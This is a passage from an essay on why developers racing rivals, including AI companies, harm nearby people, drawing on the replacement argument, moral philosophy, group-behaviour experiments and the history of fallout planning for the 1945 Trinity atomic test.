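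A precaution can also delay AI development by much less time than the precaution itself takes, because other work can continue in the meantime. Lifland's group estimated that delaying a pretraining run, the long first stage of training an AI model, by six weeks while other research went on would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland finds the result disappointing, because the aim is to slow AI down. But it also suggests that a company that fears losing its lead could take some precautions without losing much of it.

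### What the replacement argument assumes

Elon Musk warned for years that AI was dangerous and then founded an AI company. In June 2025, he explained that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that it was better to be a participant than a spectator (*Making Sense of the Death Race*).

The argument that the harm would happen anyway assumes that someone else would do the work. That is plausible for a job with many qualified applicants, but less plausible for a rare specialist. A company that pays an AI researcher millions presumably thinks the researcher would be hard to replace. Even if losing a specialist only slows the work down, the delay matters when other people can use the time to make the technology safer.

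The argument also assumes that the replacement would do the same harm, but that is often false of local harm. If the rocket company warns the residents near its test site, its competitor won't injure them instead. The company therefore can't excuse the injuries by saying that its competitor would have skipped the warning too. An engineer inside the company has a better excuse, because if the engineer refused to approve the test, the manager might find a colleague to approve the same test near the same town. Liu's worry is different because it concerns a harm that any company could cause. A competitor's AI would replace human programmers just as well.

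A replacement supplier can also do more harm than the original. In 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that other Western countries would happily supply the weapons without Britain's scruples. His answer combines the replacement argument with a claim that it matters who sells the weapons, and that claim needs evidence that Britain's scruples reduced the harm.

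A refusal may have other effects even if the company finds someone else to do the work. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His announcement drew 170 million views, and other researchers publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay later that week, but the essay gives other reasons, so the resignation may have had nothing to do with it. Most people who quit also get no such attention.

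Finally, the argument assumes that an act cannot be wrong if it makes no difference to the outcome. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused. He added that this did not excuse him, just as a murderer is not excused because someone else would have committed the murder.

### What philosophers have said about making no difference

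In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because an equally good scientist would otherwise take it. Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to count, which he illustrated with 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, yet the villagers have nothing left to eat. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if nobody could notice that share alone.

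Assigning each person a share of the harm does not answer the scientist's argument, because refusing the job would leave the same number of weapons in the world. Glover therefore considered side effects. For example, taking the job may make it more respectable, and refusing it may encourage others to refuse. If there are no such effects, someone who judges acts only by their consequences has little reason to object to taking the job.

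In 1973, Bernard Williams used the following case to criticise judging acts only by their consequences. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will do the work faster. If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for his own actions, as opposed to other people's. The objection to Williams is that by refusing, George would put his own moral purity ahead of the weapons' future victims.

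Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, neither shooter alone changed the outcome, but together they killed the victim. Similarly, several companies that each cut corners because the others do could be jointly at fault, though a company deciding alone may still ask what its own restraint would achieve.

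Another reply, made by Shelly Kagan in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), is that a small chance of making a difference can matter if the harm is large. If refusing to take part has a one in 100 chance of preventing 100 injuries, it prevents one injury on average. Mark Budolfson and others have objected that the real chance is often much too small for this argument to work. That chance depends on what everyone else will do, which researchers can measure in an experiment.

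### Mice, money and groups of eight

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested how the replacement argument affects behaviour. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, and offered each of them €10 to have a healthy young mouse killed. Anyone who refused got nothing for the choice, and the mouse would live about two more years. The researchers described how gas would kill the mice and showed participants a video of it.

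Each of 124 participants decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone in a group chose at the same time, and anyone who chose to kill got €10. If even one person chose to kill, all eight mice died. A person could therefore save the mice only if the other seven all refused the money.

Among people deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04). Every mouse in every group died. The true difference between the two rates could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points. However, a person whose choice decided the outcome for a group would kill eight mice instead of one, which should have made people in groups more reluctant.

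Participants learned afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died. Each participant who refused the money when deciding alone saved a mouse.

After choosing, people in groups estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused, in which case their own choice would have decided the outcome. Half put this chance at 10% or less. People who gave lower estimates were more likely to have chosen killing (rank correlation −0.54).

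Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let c be the amount of money that the deaths of all eight mice are worth to a person, and p the person's estimated chance of being pivotal. Refusing gives up €10 and saves the mice only with probability p, so someone who weighs consequences takes the money if

p × c ≤ €10

The researchers estimated that preventing the eight deaths was worth about €71 to the average participant. With c at €71, a person takes the money if p is below about 14%. In the inequality for the rocket engineers, p × w × H would replace w × H. People can behave worse in a group because p is smaller, even if their moral concern is the same.

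Some people would kill the mice for money even if they were deciding alone. Their presence makes it less likely that anyone else's refusal would save the mice, so people who care a little more about the mice take the money too, which makes refusing even less likely to help. Almost everyone can end up taking the money this way, even if each person would prefer that everyone refuse and the mice live.

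Falk and colleagues estimated that 13.6% of participants would refuse whatever their chance of being pivotal. That estimate depends on the assumption that how much people care about mice is unrelated to their beliefs about the group. Among people who were certain that they were not pivotal, 17.9% refused, though some of them may have misunderstood the choice.

The correlation between beliefs and choices has other possible explanations. People who took the money may have persuaded themselves afterwards that others had done so too, or may have assumed that others were like them. To check for self-serving beliefs, the researchers asked 87 people who had nothing at stake to predict behaviour in a later version of the experiment. Their average estimate was about the same as the participants'. This makes widespread self-deception less likely, but people who took the money could still have excused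 themselves by overestimating how many others did, if those who refused underestimated it and the errors cancelled out in the average.

Most participants overestimated their chance of being pivotal. Since 41.4% of people in groups refused, the chance that seven others picked at random would all refuse was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%. Refusing would therefore save only about a sixtieth of a mouse on average. Telling participants the true odds would probably have led more of them to kill.

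The later version supports that prediction. Falk and colleagues gave 481 people a choice between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Again, some decided alone and others in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's €120 donation. In some groups, people chose one after another, knowing what those before them had chosen. The groups then learned whether their donation had survived, and people got an unexpected second turn. The table gives the share who took the money.

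| How people decided | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | almost unchanged |
| In a group, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In a group, one after another | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person in such a sequence | 43.3% | 76.7% |

When group members all chose at the same time, people who thought they were less likely to be pivotal in the second round than in the first were more likely to take the money in the second. None of these groups saved its donation in the first round. When people chose in turn, two of the 30 groups saved it in each round. In the first round, about 95% of people took the money if someone before them had cancelled the donation, compared with about 32% if nobody had. Taking the money did no further harm once the donation was gone, so the replacement argument was correct in those cases.

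People who went first in a sequence had no such excuse and behaved much like people deciding alone. But after seeing the donation fail, most of them took the money in the second round. A developer that has held back once and seen its rivals go ahead may also be less willing to hold back again.

These experiments had no prize for being first, so they are evidence about the replacement argument, not about races. One selfish person was enough to cause the harm, as when any of several companies could release a dangerous technology. Under many safety procedures, however, a single refusal is enough to stop a launch, and an official who knows this has a much weaker excuse for approving it. When managers spread responsibility across departments, the effect may depend on whether one person's refusal can prevent the harm.

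### Blame and social norms

The replacement argument may also affect how other people judge the developer. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people to imagine a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. The researchers varied how many other villagers could have done each job and how likely they were to be available. In three experiments, people held a worker less responsible for the ship if that worker would have been easier to replace.

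Their model calculates the probability that the outcome would have changed without the worker. Suppose each possible substitute is available half the time. If the village has three spare carpenters, the chance that none can help is one in eight. If it has one spare tailor, the chance is one in two, so the tailor who did the work gets more credit than the carpenter. A ship is a good outcome, however, and people may judge replaceable workers differently when the outcome is harmful.

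Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, asked 1,002 Americans how much punishment people deserved for harmful acts. In one story, some participants read that a climber knowingly strapped a friend into a faulty harness and the friend fell to her death, while others read that three people did this together. Participants assigned less punishment to a member of a group than to someone who acted alone, both for intentional killings and for accidental deaths. When an attempted murder failed, acting in a group made no significant difference. This suggests that participants punished group members less because they thought each had caused less of the death, not because they thought them less malicious.

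This result only partly supports the idea that replaceable wrongdoers get less blame, because acting together is different from being replaceable. If the result applies to races, a developer whose competitors are equally careless can expect a milder reaction from the public. That would lower both C, the private risk of cutting corners, and the developer's own sense of guilt.

Social norms can limit the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested whether people act more selfishly when another person would otherwise take the same selfish action. They did when there was no social norm that the action was immoral, but when there was such a norm, whether someone else would otherwise do it made no clear difference.

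This may help explain the results with the mice. Nearly half of those who decided alone took the money, so the participants did not firmly agree that taking it was wrong. Engineers might resist the replacement argument better if their profession treats an unannounced test as plainly unacceptable, and give in to it more easily when a technology is too new to have settled rules.

### When the justifications are true

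People can believe that some harm is necessary and still avoid unnecessary harm. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water, a material the Allies feared Germany would use to build an atomic bomb. The saboteurs knew that Norwegian passengers would probably die, and some did. They couldn't openly warn the passengers without alerting the Germans, but they helped arrange for the shipment to travel on a Sunday, when the ferry usually carried fewer people. Their belief that the attack was necessary was reasonable at the time, although Germany turned out to be far from having a bomb.

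A developer would need recent evidence of the rival's progress, an estimate of how much time the harmful shortcut saves, and a record of the alternatives it tried to show that a harm is necessary. It should also be able to say what would change its mind. Amodei, for instance, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. People who sincerely believed their reason for racing should reconsider when that reason disappears, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

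The best evidence for the replacement argument, that someone else would do the work anyway, is what happened when someone refused or dropped out. A company could look at how long it took to replace people who quit over safety, or whether a competitor quickly supplied a product that another had withheld. In the protein races that Hill and Stein found, a second team had independently finished the same structure, so the structure would probably have become available without the winner. Even so, a careless team couldn't blame its own mistakes on the competition.

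Experiments could also test whether developers really rely on these beliefs. Researchers could give engineers a project that endangers a nearby town, ask them why they would skip a warning, and then tell some of them that their rival had dropped out. If those engineers had skipped the warning because they feared the rival would win, they should now give it. Researchers do not appear to have published such an experiment.

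## Group identity and whose harm counts

When developers call a harm necessary, they usually mean that their country or company needs it. But the people harmed locally often belong to that same group. If American engineers rush a rocket test to beat a foreign competitor, the residents they endanger are Americans too. The New Mexico residents near the Trinity test likewise belonged to the nation the bomb was meant to protect. Loyalty to their country should therefore make the engineers more careful.

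People readily favour their in-group, the group they feel part of. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) note that assigning people at random to arbitrary groups is enough to produce this favouritism. But a person belongs to several groups at once. The residents share the engineers' nationality but aren't part of the project team, whose members see each other every day.

### How loyalty can endanger one's own side

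Loyalty gives the engineers a reason to care about the residents, but also a reason to want their country to win. Let a be the weight they give to the welfare of their compatriots. Skipping the warning brings the engineers themselves a gain g and a private risk C. It does the residents an expected harm H, and it brings the rest of the country an expected benefit B by making victory more likely. The engineers skip the warning if

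g + a × B > C + a × H

This is the inequality *G* > *C* + *w* × *H*, with *G* split into a personal part and a national part, and *w* replaced by *a*.

Suppose g = 2, C = 3, H = 10 and B = 15. If a is 0.1, the left side is 3.5 and the right side is 4, so the engineers give the warning. If they become more patriotic and a rises to 0.5, the left side is 9.5 and the right side is 8, so they skip the warning even though they now care five times as much about the residents. If B were only 5, they would give the warning at either level of loyalty. Greater loyalty therefore protects the residents only if the engineers believe that haste helps the country less than it harms the residents. Engineers who overestimate how close the foreign competitor is will also overestimate B.

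Engineers may also think of injured residents as sharing in a sacrifice for the nation, like soldiers. This makes the injuries easier to accept because they seem honourable rather than wrongful. But soldiers usually know they are in danger, whereas nobody has told the residents. An engineer who sincerely saw the residents this way would presumably want to thank and compensate them afterwards, so one who would rather they never found out is probably using the idea as an excuse.

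Finally, the engineers may not feel that the residents belong to their side at all.

### Groups compete more harshly than individuals

Acting for a group can change how people treat an opponent, even when no one else is at risk. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in games that mix shared and opposing interests, mostly versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Groups were generally more competitive than individuals, especially when members decided together, when participants could talk freely and when the conflict of interest was severe.

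Wildschut and Insko (2025) ran one of the largest experiments, reported in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*. They told each of 398 students in Southampton either that they would deal once with another student, or that they belonged to a group of about ten that would deal with another group. In the standard version of the game, each side earned 60 credits per person if both cooperated and 40 if both competed. If only one side competed, it earned 80 and the other earned 20. Two further versions gave one side more control over the credits than the other.

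Across all versions, 74% of students in groups chose to compete, compared with 63% of those acting for themselves (p = 0.042). In the standard version, the figures were 69% and 43%. Students in groups never met their fellow members and decided alone, believing that a majority vote would settle the group's choice. The idea of being in a group was therefore enough to make them more likely to compete.

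Groups distrusted the other side more than individuals did, but their competitiveness was most closely correlated with their wish to earn more than the other side. The students rated their motives after choosing, so some may have reported motives that fit their choices. When one side had more control, it competed 80% of the time and the other side 65%. This may matter for local harm, since a developer usually has far more control over its neighbours' lives than they have over its project, but the experiment tested behaviour towards a weaker opponent rather than a bystander.

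A member of a group may also compete because the other members seem to expect it. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) tested this in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, with 236 women who played the same kind of game for money. Some played for themselves, and others for a group of three that would share its earnings. Half expected to discuss their decision afterwards with the two other people on their side of the room, and the other half expected nobody to find out what they chose. The table gives the share of competitive choices.

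| | Playing alone | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Decision discussed with own side | 14% | 50% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. Among those who expected a discussion, 55% of group members thought the others on their side wanted them to compete, compared with 14% of people playing alone. This experiment suggests that making developers answer for their decisions, a common proposal for reducing harm, can increase it if they answer only to their own team. A test director who had to explain an unannounced test to the residents would face a different expectation.

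Discussion within a group can also make it more competitive. Wildschut and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups of three recorded their individual preferences and then agreed on a joint choice. Groups competed 91% of the time when two members wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two wanted to cooperate. A lone engineer who wants to hurry may therefore persuade two cautious colleagues more easily than a lone cautious engineer could persuade two who want to hurry.

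A strong conscience may not make people less competitive when they act for a group. Wildschut and Insko cite research in which people prone to guilt competed less than others when acting for themselves, but more when acting for a group with its welfare in mind. They may feel that holding back would let their group down.

These results apply to a race only if both sides would gain from cooperating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the prize cannot be divided and nothing else is at stake, individuals have as little reason to cooperate as groups do, and some researchers expect them to behave the same way. A race between AI companies or states that could all suffer from an accident is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

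Competing hard is also different from breaking rules, and *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* (Zhu, Zheng and Hu, 2023) found less cheating in teams than among individuals. Chinese students reported how many idioms they had found in a grid that contained only two, and could earn a bonus of 15 yuan by beating their opponent. Students competing alone overstated their score by 2.23 idioms on average, and those in teams of three by 0.86. In a second experiment, the figures were 3.35 and 1.75. Members who were confident in their team cheated less, and Zhu and colleagues see this as a reason for the difference. Some members may instead have left the cheating to their teammates.

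However, students who identified more strongly with their team cheated more. Being in a team and being loyal to it may therefore have opposite effects. The teams had existed for only minutes, whereas engineers may spend years in theirs.

### Helping one's own side and hurting the other

Groups might compete harshly because their members want to help each other or because they want to hurt the other side. The prisoner's dilemma cannot separate these motives, because the competitive choice both helps a player's own group and hurts the other. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv published a game that gives players a separate option for each. It has two groups of three players, and each player has tokens worth 2 units each if kept. A player can give a token to a pool that pays 1 unit to every member of the player's own group, or to a second pool that does the same and also takes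 1 unit from every member of the other group.

In the game, players can give to either of two pools. Both cost the player a net 1 unit and bring each of the two teammates 1 unit, but giving to the second also leaves the other group worse off, which is the only reason to prefer it. Players gave almost exclusively to the first. Letting group members talk beforehand made them more generous to each other but no more aggressive toward the other group. When different participants played a repeated version, conflict was also lower if they could help their own side without hurting the other.

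If developers are like these players, most of the harm they do out of loyalty will be a side effect of trying to help their own group. That is somewhat reassuring for rivals but not for neighbours, because a rushed test can injure them even if nobody means to. The game also gave loyal players a harmless way to help their group, whereas engineers in a race may believe they can help only by hurrying.

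Loyalty to a large group may also weaken when its members compete with each other. *Study finds motivation to compete is stronger with in-group members* (Papma, 2024) reports on a cross-country study in which people competed more with members of their own group than with outsiders or strangers, which researchers call the "nasty neighbour effect". *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* describes two experiments with arbitrary groups in which people stopped favouring their own group once they had to compete within it, however strongly they identified with it.

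These findings cast doubt on national loyalty as a safeguard when the competing companies are from the same country. They could also apply to residents who obstruct a project. A town that demands quieter hours or sues to stop a test is competing with the engineers over the schedule, and the engineers may then see its residents as opponents even though they are fellow citizens.

### Unethical acts for an employer

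For most engineers, the company is a more immediate group than the nation. Umphress and Bingham (2011) define unethical pro-organisational behaviour as unethical acts that employees intend to benefit their organisation, its members or both, such as hiding a product's dangers from customers or shredding documents. In their account, loyal employees may do such things because they overlook the moral content of the act, a process that resembles ethical fading.

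Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, expected employees who identified strongly with their employer to be more willing to act unethically on its behalf. Two field studies supported this only for employees who also believed strongly in returning favours. According to BYU's *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, the researchers were surprised that believing in the company's mission was not enough. A company that treats its engineers generously may therefore make them feel obliged to it without ever asking for anything in return.

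Later studies found a weak overall link between identifying with an organization and behaving unethically on its behalf. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (2023), a meta-analysis by Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, combined 31 samples with 8,861 people and found an average correlation of 0.188 (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.251). At that correlation, differences in identification account for about 3.5% of the variation in this behaviour.

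Much of what looks like loyalty may be self-interest. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that unethical behaviour meant to benefit an employer had an average correlation of 0.33 with traits and attitudes linked to self-interest, and 0.09 with those linked to helping others. An engineer who hides a fault "for the company" may be thinking of a promotion or the value of their shares. In that case, the payoffs explain the harm, and appeals to loyalty would do little to prevent it.

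The most relevant evidence on competition comes from three studies in China and the United States. Employees who identified more with their organisation were more willing to act unethically for it, partly because they were more prone to moral disengagement. This link was stronger when they saw their organisation as competing with others. The studies used surveys and imagined situations, so they measured what people said they had done or would do. None of this research looked specifically at harm to people living near the work, or compared a race with ordinary competition.

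### Moral exclusion and indifference

Developers may not see the people nearby as belonging to the group they owe fair treatment. Opotow (1990), in *Moral exclusion and injustice*, uses the term moral exclusion for perceiving a person or group as outside the boundary within which moral rules and fairness apply. Those excluded seem expendable or undeserving, or hardly seem to exist.

Indifference is more ordinary than moral exclusion. Most people give less weight to strangers than to friends, and an engineer who gives every stranger a weight (w) of 0.1 may neglect the town without thinking less of its people than of anyone else. That engineer would still agree that strangers have a right to a warning, whereas one who morally excludes the townspeople would apply that rule to other strangers but not to them. If w is 0.5 for a wealthy suburb and 0.1 for a poor town facing the same danger, indifference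 to strangers in general cannot explain the gap. Researchers could distinguish the two attitudes by asking engineers whether they would fire the engine near each place without warning.

A remark made two years after the Castle Bravo test is an example of exclusion in speech. In 1956, Merril Eisenbud, a safety official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, was discussing what scientists could learn from Marshall Islanders living on a contaminated atoll. He said that they did not live as "civilized people" do, but were "more like us than the mice". The islanders lived under American administration but were not American citizens. By comparing them with mice as sources of data, Eisenbud had at least begun to apply different rules to them, though his remark does not prove that such attitudes led to the test.

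*Distinguishing two meanings of moral exclusion* separates two ways researchers have used the term. Someone may believe that moral principles don't apply to the victims, or may accept that they do but think the harm is justified in this case. Two experiments found evidence compatible with each meaning. An engineer who holds the necessity belief excludes the residents only in the second sense and might relent if the rival dropped out, but one who thinks the residents were never owed a warning would have little reason to relent.

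A race could plausibly lead developers to divide people into those who help them win and those who do not, and to exclude the second group from moral concern. Opotow (1994) proposed in *Predicting Protection* that people extend moral consideration more readily to those who seem similar, useful or in need. The residents contribute nothing to the engine, so a team that judges people by their usefulness to the project might begin to disregard them. Nobody appears to have tested whether races have this effect.

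### Nation, company and profession

An engineer may identify with a nation, a company and a profession, and each identity can lead the engineer to see local residents differently. To a patriot, the residents are compatriots, but so are the millions who would benefit from victory. To a loyal employee, they are usually outsiders, unless the company depends on the town for workers or permits. Many professions, however, define good work partly by how it affects outsiders. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". It also requires them to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if a superior overrules them in a way that endangers life.

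Under such a code, giving the warning is part of being a good engineer. The code can also weaken the replacement argument, because a manager who looks for a more compliant colleague will find people who have accepted the same rule. But it offers limited protection to those who follow it. In 1972, San Francisco's new BART rail system dismissed three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train control. Months later, the control system failed and a train ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. The IEEE, a professional body for electrical engineers, argued in court that the engineers had a duty to protect the public, but only after they had lost their jobs.

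Reminding people of their profession may strengthen its norms, including bad ones. In a 2014 experiment, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Those first asked about their work reported winning 58% of their tosses, while those first asked about their leisure time reported winning 52%. A later study of bankers in other regions did not find this effect.

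AI developers have weaker professional institutions than bridge engineers. They need no licence to train a model, and no professional body can stop them from working. Staff can still act together, as they did in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The employees cited Google's motto, "Don't be evil", so they were appealing to the company's identity as well as to their own consciences. They were objecting mainly to involvement in war, so the protest is weak evidence about whether staff would defend a company's neighbours or test subjects.

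### An experiment on bystanders from one's own side

Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that research on unethical behaviour in contests between groups was still limited. Studies of harm to bystanders on one's own side during such contests are even rarer. The experiments above measured how people treated opponents or teammates, or how honest they were, and the employee surveys rarely covered who was harmed.

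A direct test would divide participants into two large sides and have small teams from each solve an engineering puzzle. A team could save time by skipping a safety check, but skipping it would create a one in five chance that a real bystander lost £10. Some teams would race a team from the other side for a prize. Others would have the same deadline and the same chance of earning the prize, but no opponent. The bystander would come from the team's own side, the other side or neither.

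If loyalty protects people, racing teams should skip the check less often when the bystander is from their own side. The researchers could test whether victory matters more than members' welfare by varying how many others on that side would benefit from a win while keeping the team's own prize the same. This changes B but not g. If teams endanger their own bystander more often when more people would benefit, loyalty is contributing to the harm. The researchers could test for moral exclusion by varying only how they describe the bystander, for example as a supporter of the project or as someone who has complained about it.

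The experiment would have to be large. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of teams that skip the check takes about 360 teams in each of two conditions. Showing that racing's effect is 10 percentage points larger for one kind of bystander than for another takes roughly twice as many teams in each of four conditions, or about 2,800 in total. Losing £10 is much milder than an injury, so a second study should ask working engineers about realistic projects. In both studies, some participants should expect to explain their decision to their own team and others to the bystander, because the Southampton experiment suggests that the audience could matter as much as the race.

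## The atomic bomb project and the people living near the Trinity test

The Manhattan Project's first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, spread radioactive dust over American ranches. Many of its scientists had joined because they believed they were racing Germany, which surrendered ten weeks before the test. The project's leaders wrote down much of what they knew about the danger, so the case can help show whether a race explains harm to people living nearby.

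### From a race with Germany to a war with Japan

According to the Nuclear Museum, German scientists were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and many physicists elsewhere believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead in developing a bomb. Makhijani writes in *“Always” the target?* (1995) that the refugee scientists from Europe, like their American and British colleagues, joined the project to get the bomb before Hitler did.

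In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew, and the warning also helped him argue for a faster American effort. At about the same time, Germany decided against a large programme, so the race was largely a perceived one from then on. German experts thought a bomb would take immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

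American officials were slow to give up the idea that they were racing Germany. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, an Allied team searching captured laboratories in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945. His caution was understandable,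 but Wellerstein notes that the uncertainty was also convenient for him, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left on moral grounds once the German threat had faded. In March 1944, Groves shocked him by saying over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, Rotblat dates his decision to leave to that October, when the head of the British team told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers, who had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying, forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not persuade anyone else. He did not publish his account until 1985, and Wellerstein mentions that other factors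 may have contributed to his departure.

*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later said that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. His account resembles ethical fading, though he described pressure to finish quickly rather than competition with a rival.

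Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that scientists at the Chicago laboratory had largely solved their main problems by 1944, so work was less intense there than at Los Alamos. They began to discuss what the bomb would do to the world, and in June 1945 a group of them urged the government to demonstrate it in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. More time may have helped them notice the moral question, but Chicago also had some unusually persistent critics of the bomb, such as Leo Szilard. The group's report was about Japanese cities and a future arms race, not the ranchers of New Mexico.

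Scientists also knew little about their leaders' plans. Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg told Makhijani that they had expected Germany to be the target until it surrendered or was close to defeat. Yet senior officials discussing targets in May 1943 had favoured the Japanese fleet, partly because they thought the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. In April 1945, Groves wrote that Japan had always been the expected target. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, he later claimed that President Roosevelt had been willing in December 1944 to use the bomb on Germany.

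The project's leaders kept up the pace of work after Germany's defeat, but their reason for it changed. In March 1945, Groves recorded a conversation with a War Department official in which they agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but that they still had to go ahead. The following month, he told Stimson that the bomb would shorten the war, save American lives and make the country safer if it kept its lead. The leaders therefore still believed the bomb was necessary without the original reason for building it. The war with Japan gave them a serious new reason, since soldiers were dying every day, but they also had private reasons to continue. Makhijani quotes a War Department official who joked that if the project failed, Congress would never investigate anything else.

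### What the planners knew about fallout

The project needed a test because one of its two bomb designs was so complicated that it might fail in combat and leave its plutonium in enemy hands. In 1944, Groves chose a site in the New Mexico desert. One of his conditions was that no Native Americans live on it, because he did not want to deal with the secretary of the interior, who was responsible for Indian affairs. Some ranchers lived about 13 miles from the explosion site, and tens of thousands of people lived within 50 miles, according to the National Park Service's *Trinity Test Downwinders*.

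In 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned about fallout, the radioactive dust that drops from the cloud after a nuclear explosion. They wrote that wind could carry radioactive material from a bomb and kill many civilians, and they recommended measuring the danger area so that people could be told to keep out. In *Trinity*, Tucker and Alvarez (2019) argue that the project's leaders lost sight of this warning and did not form a fallout team until less than a month before the test.

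In a June 1945 memorandum, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to evacuate. They estimated that a person in the area could receive about 22 roentgens within hours, while Los Alamos allowed its workers 0.1 a day. The roentgen measures exposure to X-rays and gamma rays, and several hundred within a short time can kill. Hirschfelder and Magee suggested covering the ground at the test site with crushed rock, concrete slurry and oil to hold down the dust. Hirschfelder later said that very few people believed the forecast, but that the project did not ignore the possibility.

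James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, took a plan for monitoring and evacuation to Groves. Nolan recalled years later that Groves asked him, "are you a Hearst propagandist?", a reference to the newspaper publisher, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Groves feared that an evacuation would attract reporters. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, eventually persuaded him to approve the plan by pointing to the risk of lawsuits. When Groves had visited Los Alamos in April to hear about the test, his first questions had been about legal claims, according to *The Trinity Test*, part of a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He rejected warning residents in advance because the danger seemed modest in the right weather.

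Six days before the test, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, approved a recommendation to evacuate people if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens. That is 600 to 1,000 times the daily limit for a Los Alamos worker. The limit for staff at the test was 5 roentgens in a single exposure. An emergency limit is normally higher than a working limit because moving people can itself do harm, so the gap does not by itself prove that the planners cared less about residents. However, unlike the staff, the residents did not know about the danger. The evacuation limit also covered only radiation from outside the body, not from dust that people might breathe in or swallow.

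The army prepared for a possible evacuation. Its intelligence agents tried to map everyone living within 40 miles of the test site. Near the village of Bingham, the army stationed 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles and enough shelter and supplies for 450 people for two days. Officials also wrote a cover story that an ammunition dump had exploded. If they had to move residents, they would say that gas shells had been stored there.

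The test date left little room to wait for better weather. The project's meteorologist had first recommended 18 to 21 July, but Groves wanted a result for the American leaders meeting Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin, and asked for 14 July. Oppenheimer replied that the bomb could not be ready before 16 July. The meteorologist agreed to that date even though he expected thunderstorms.

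### The morning of 16 July and the Ratliff family

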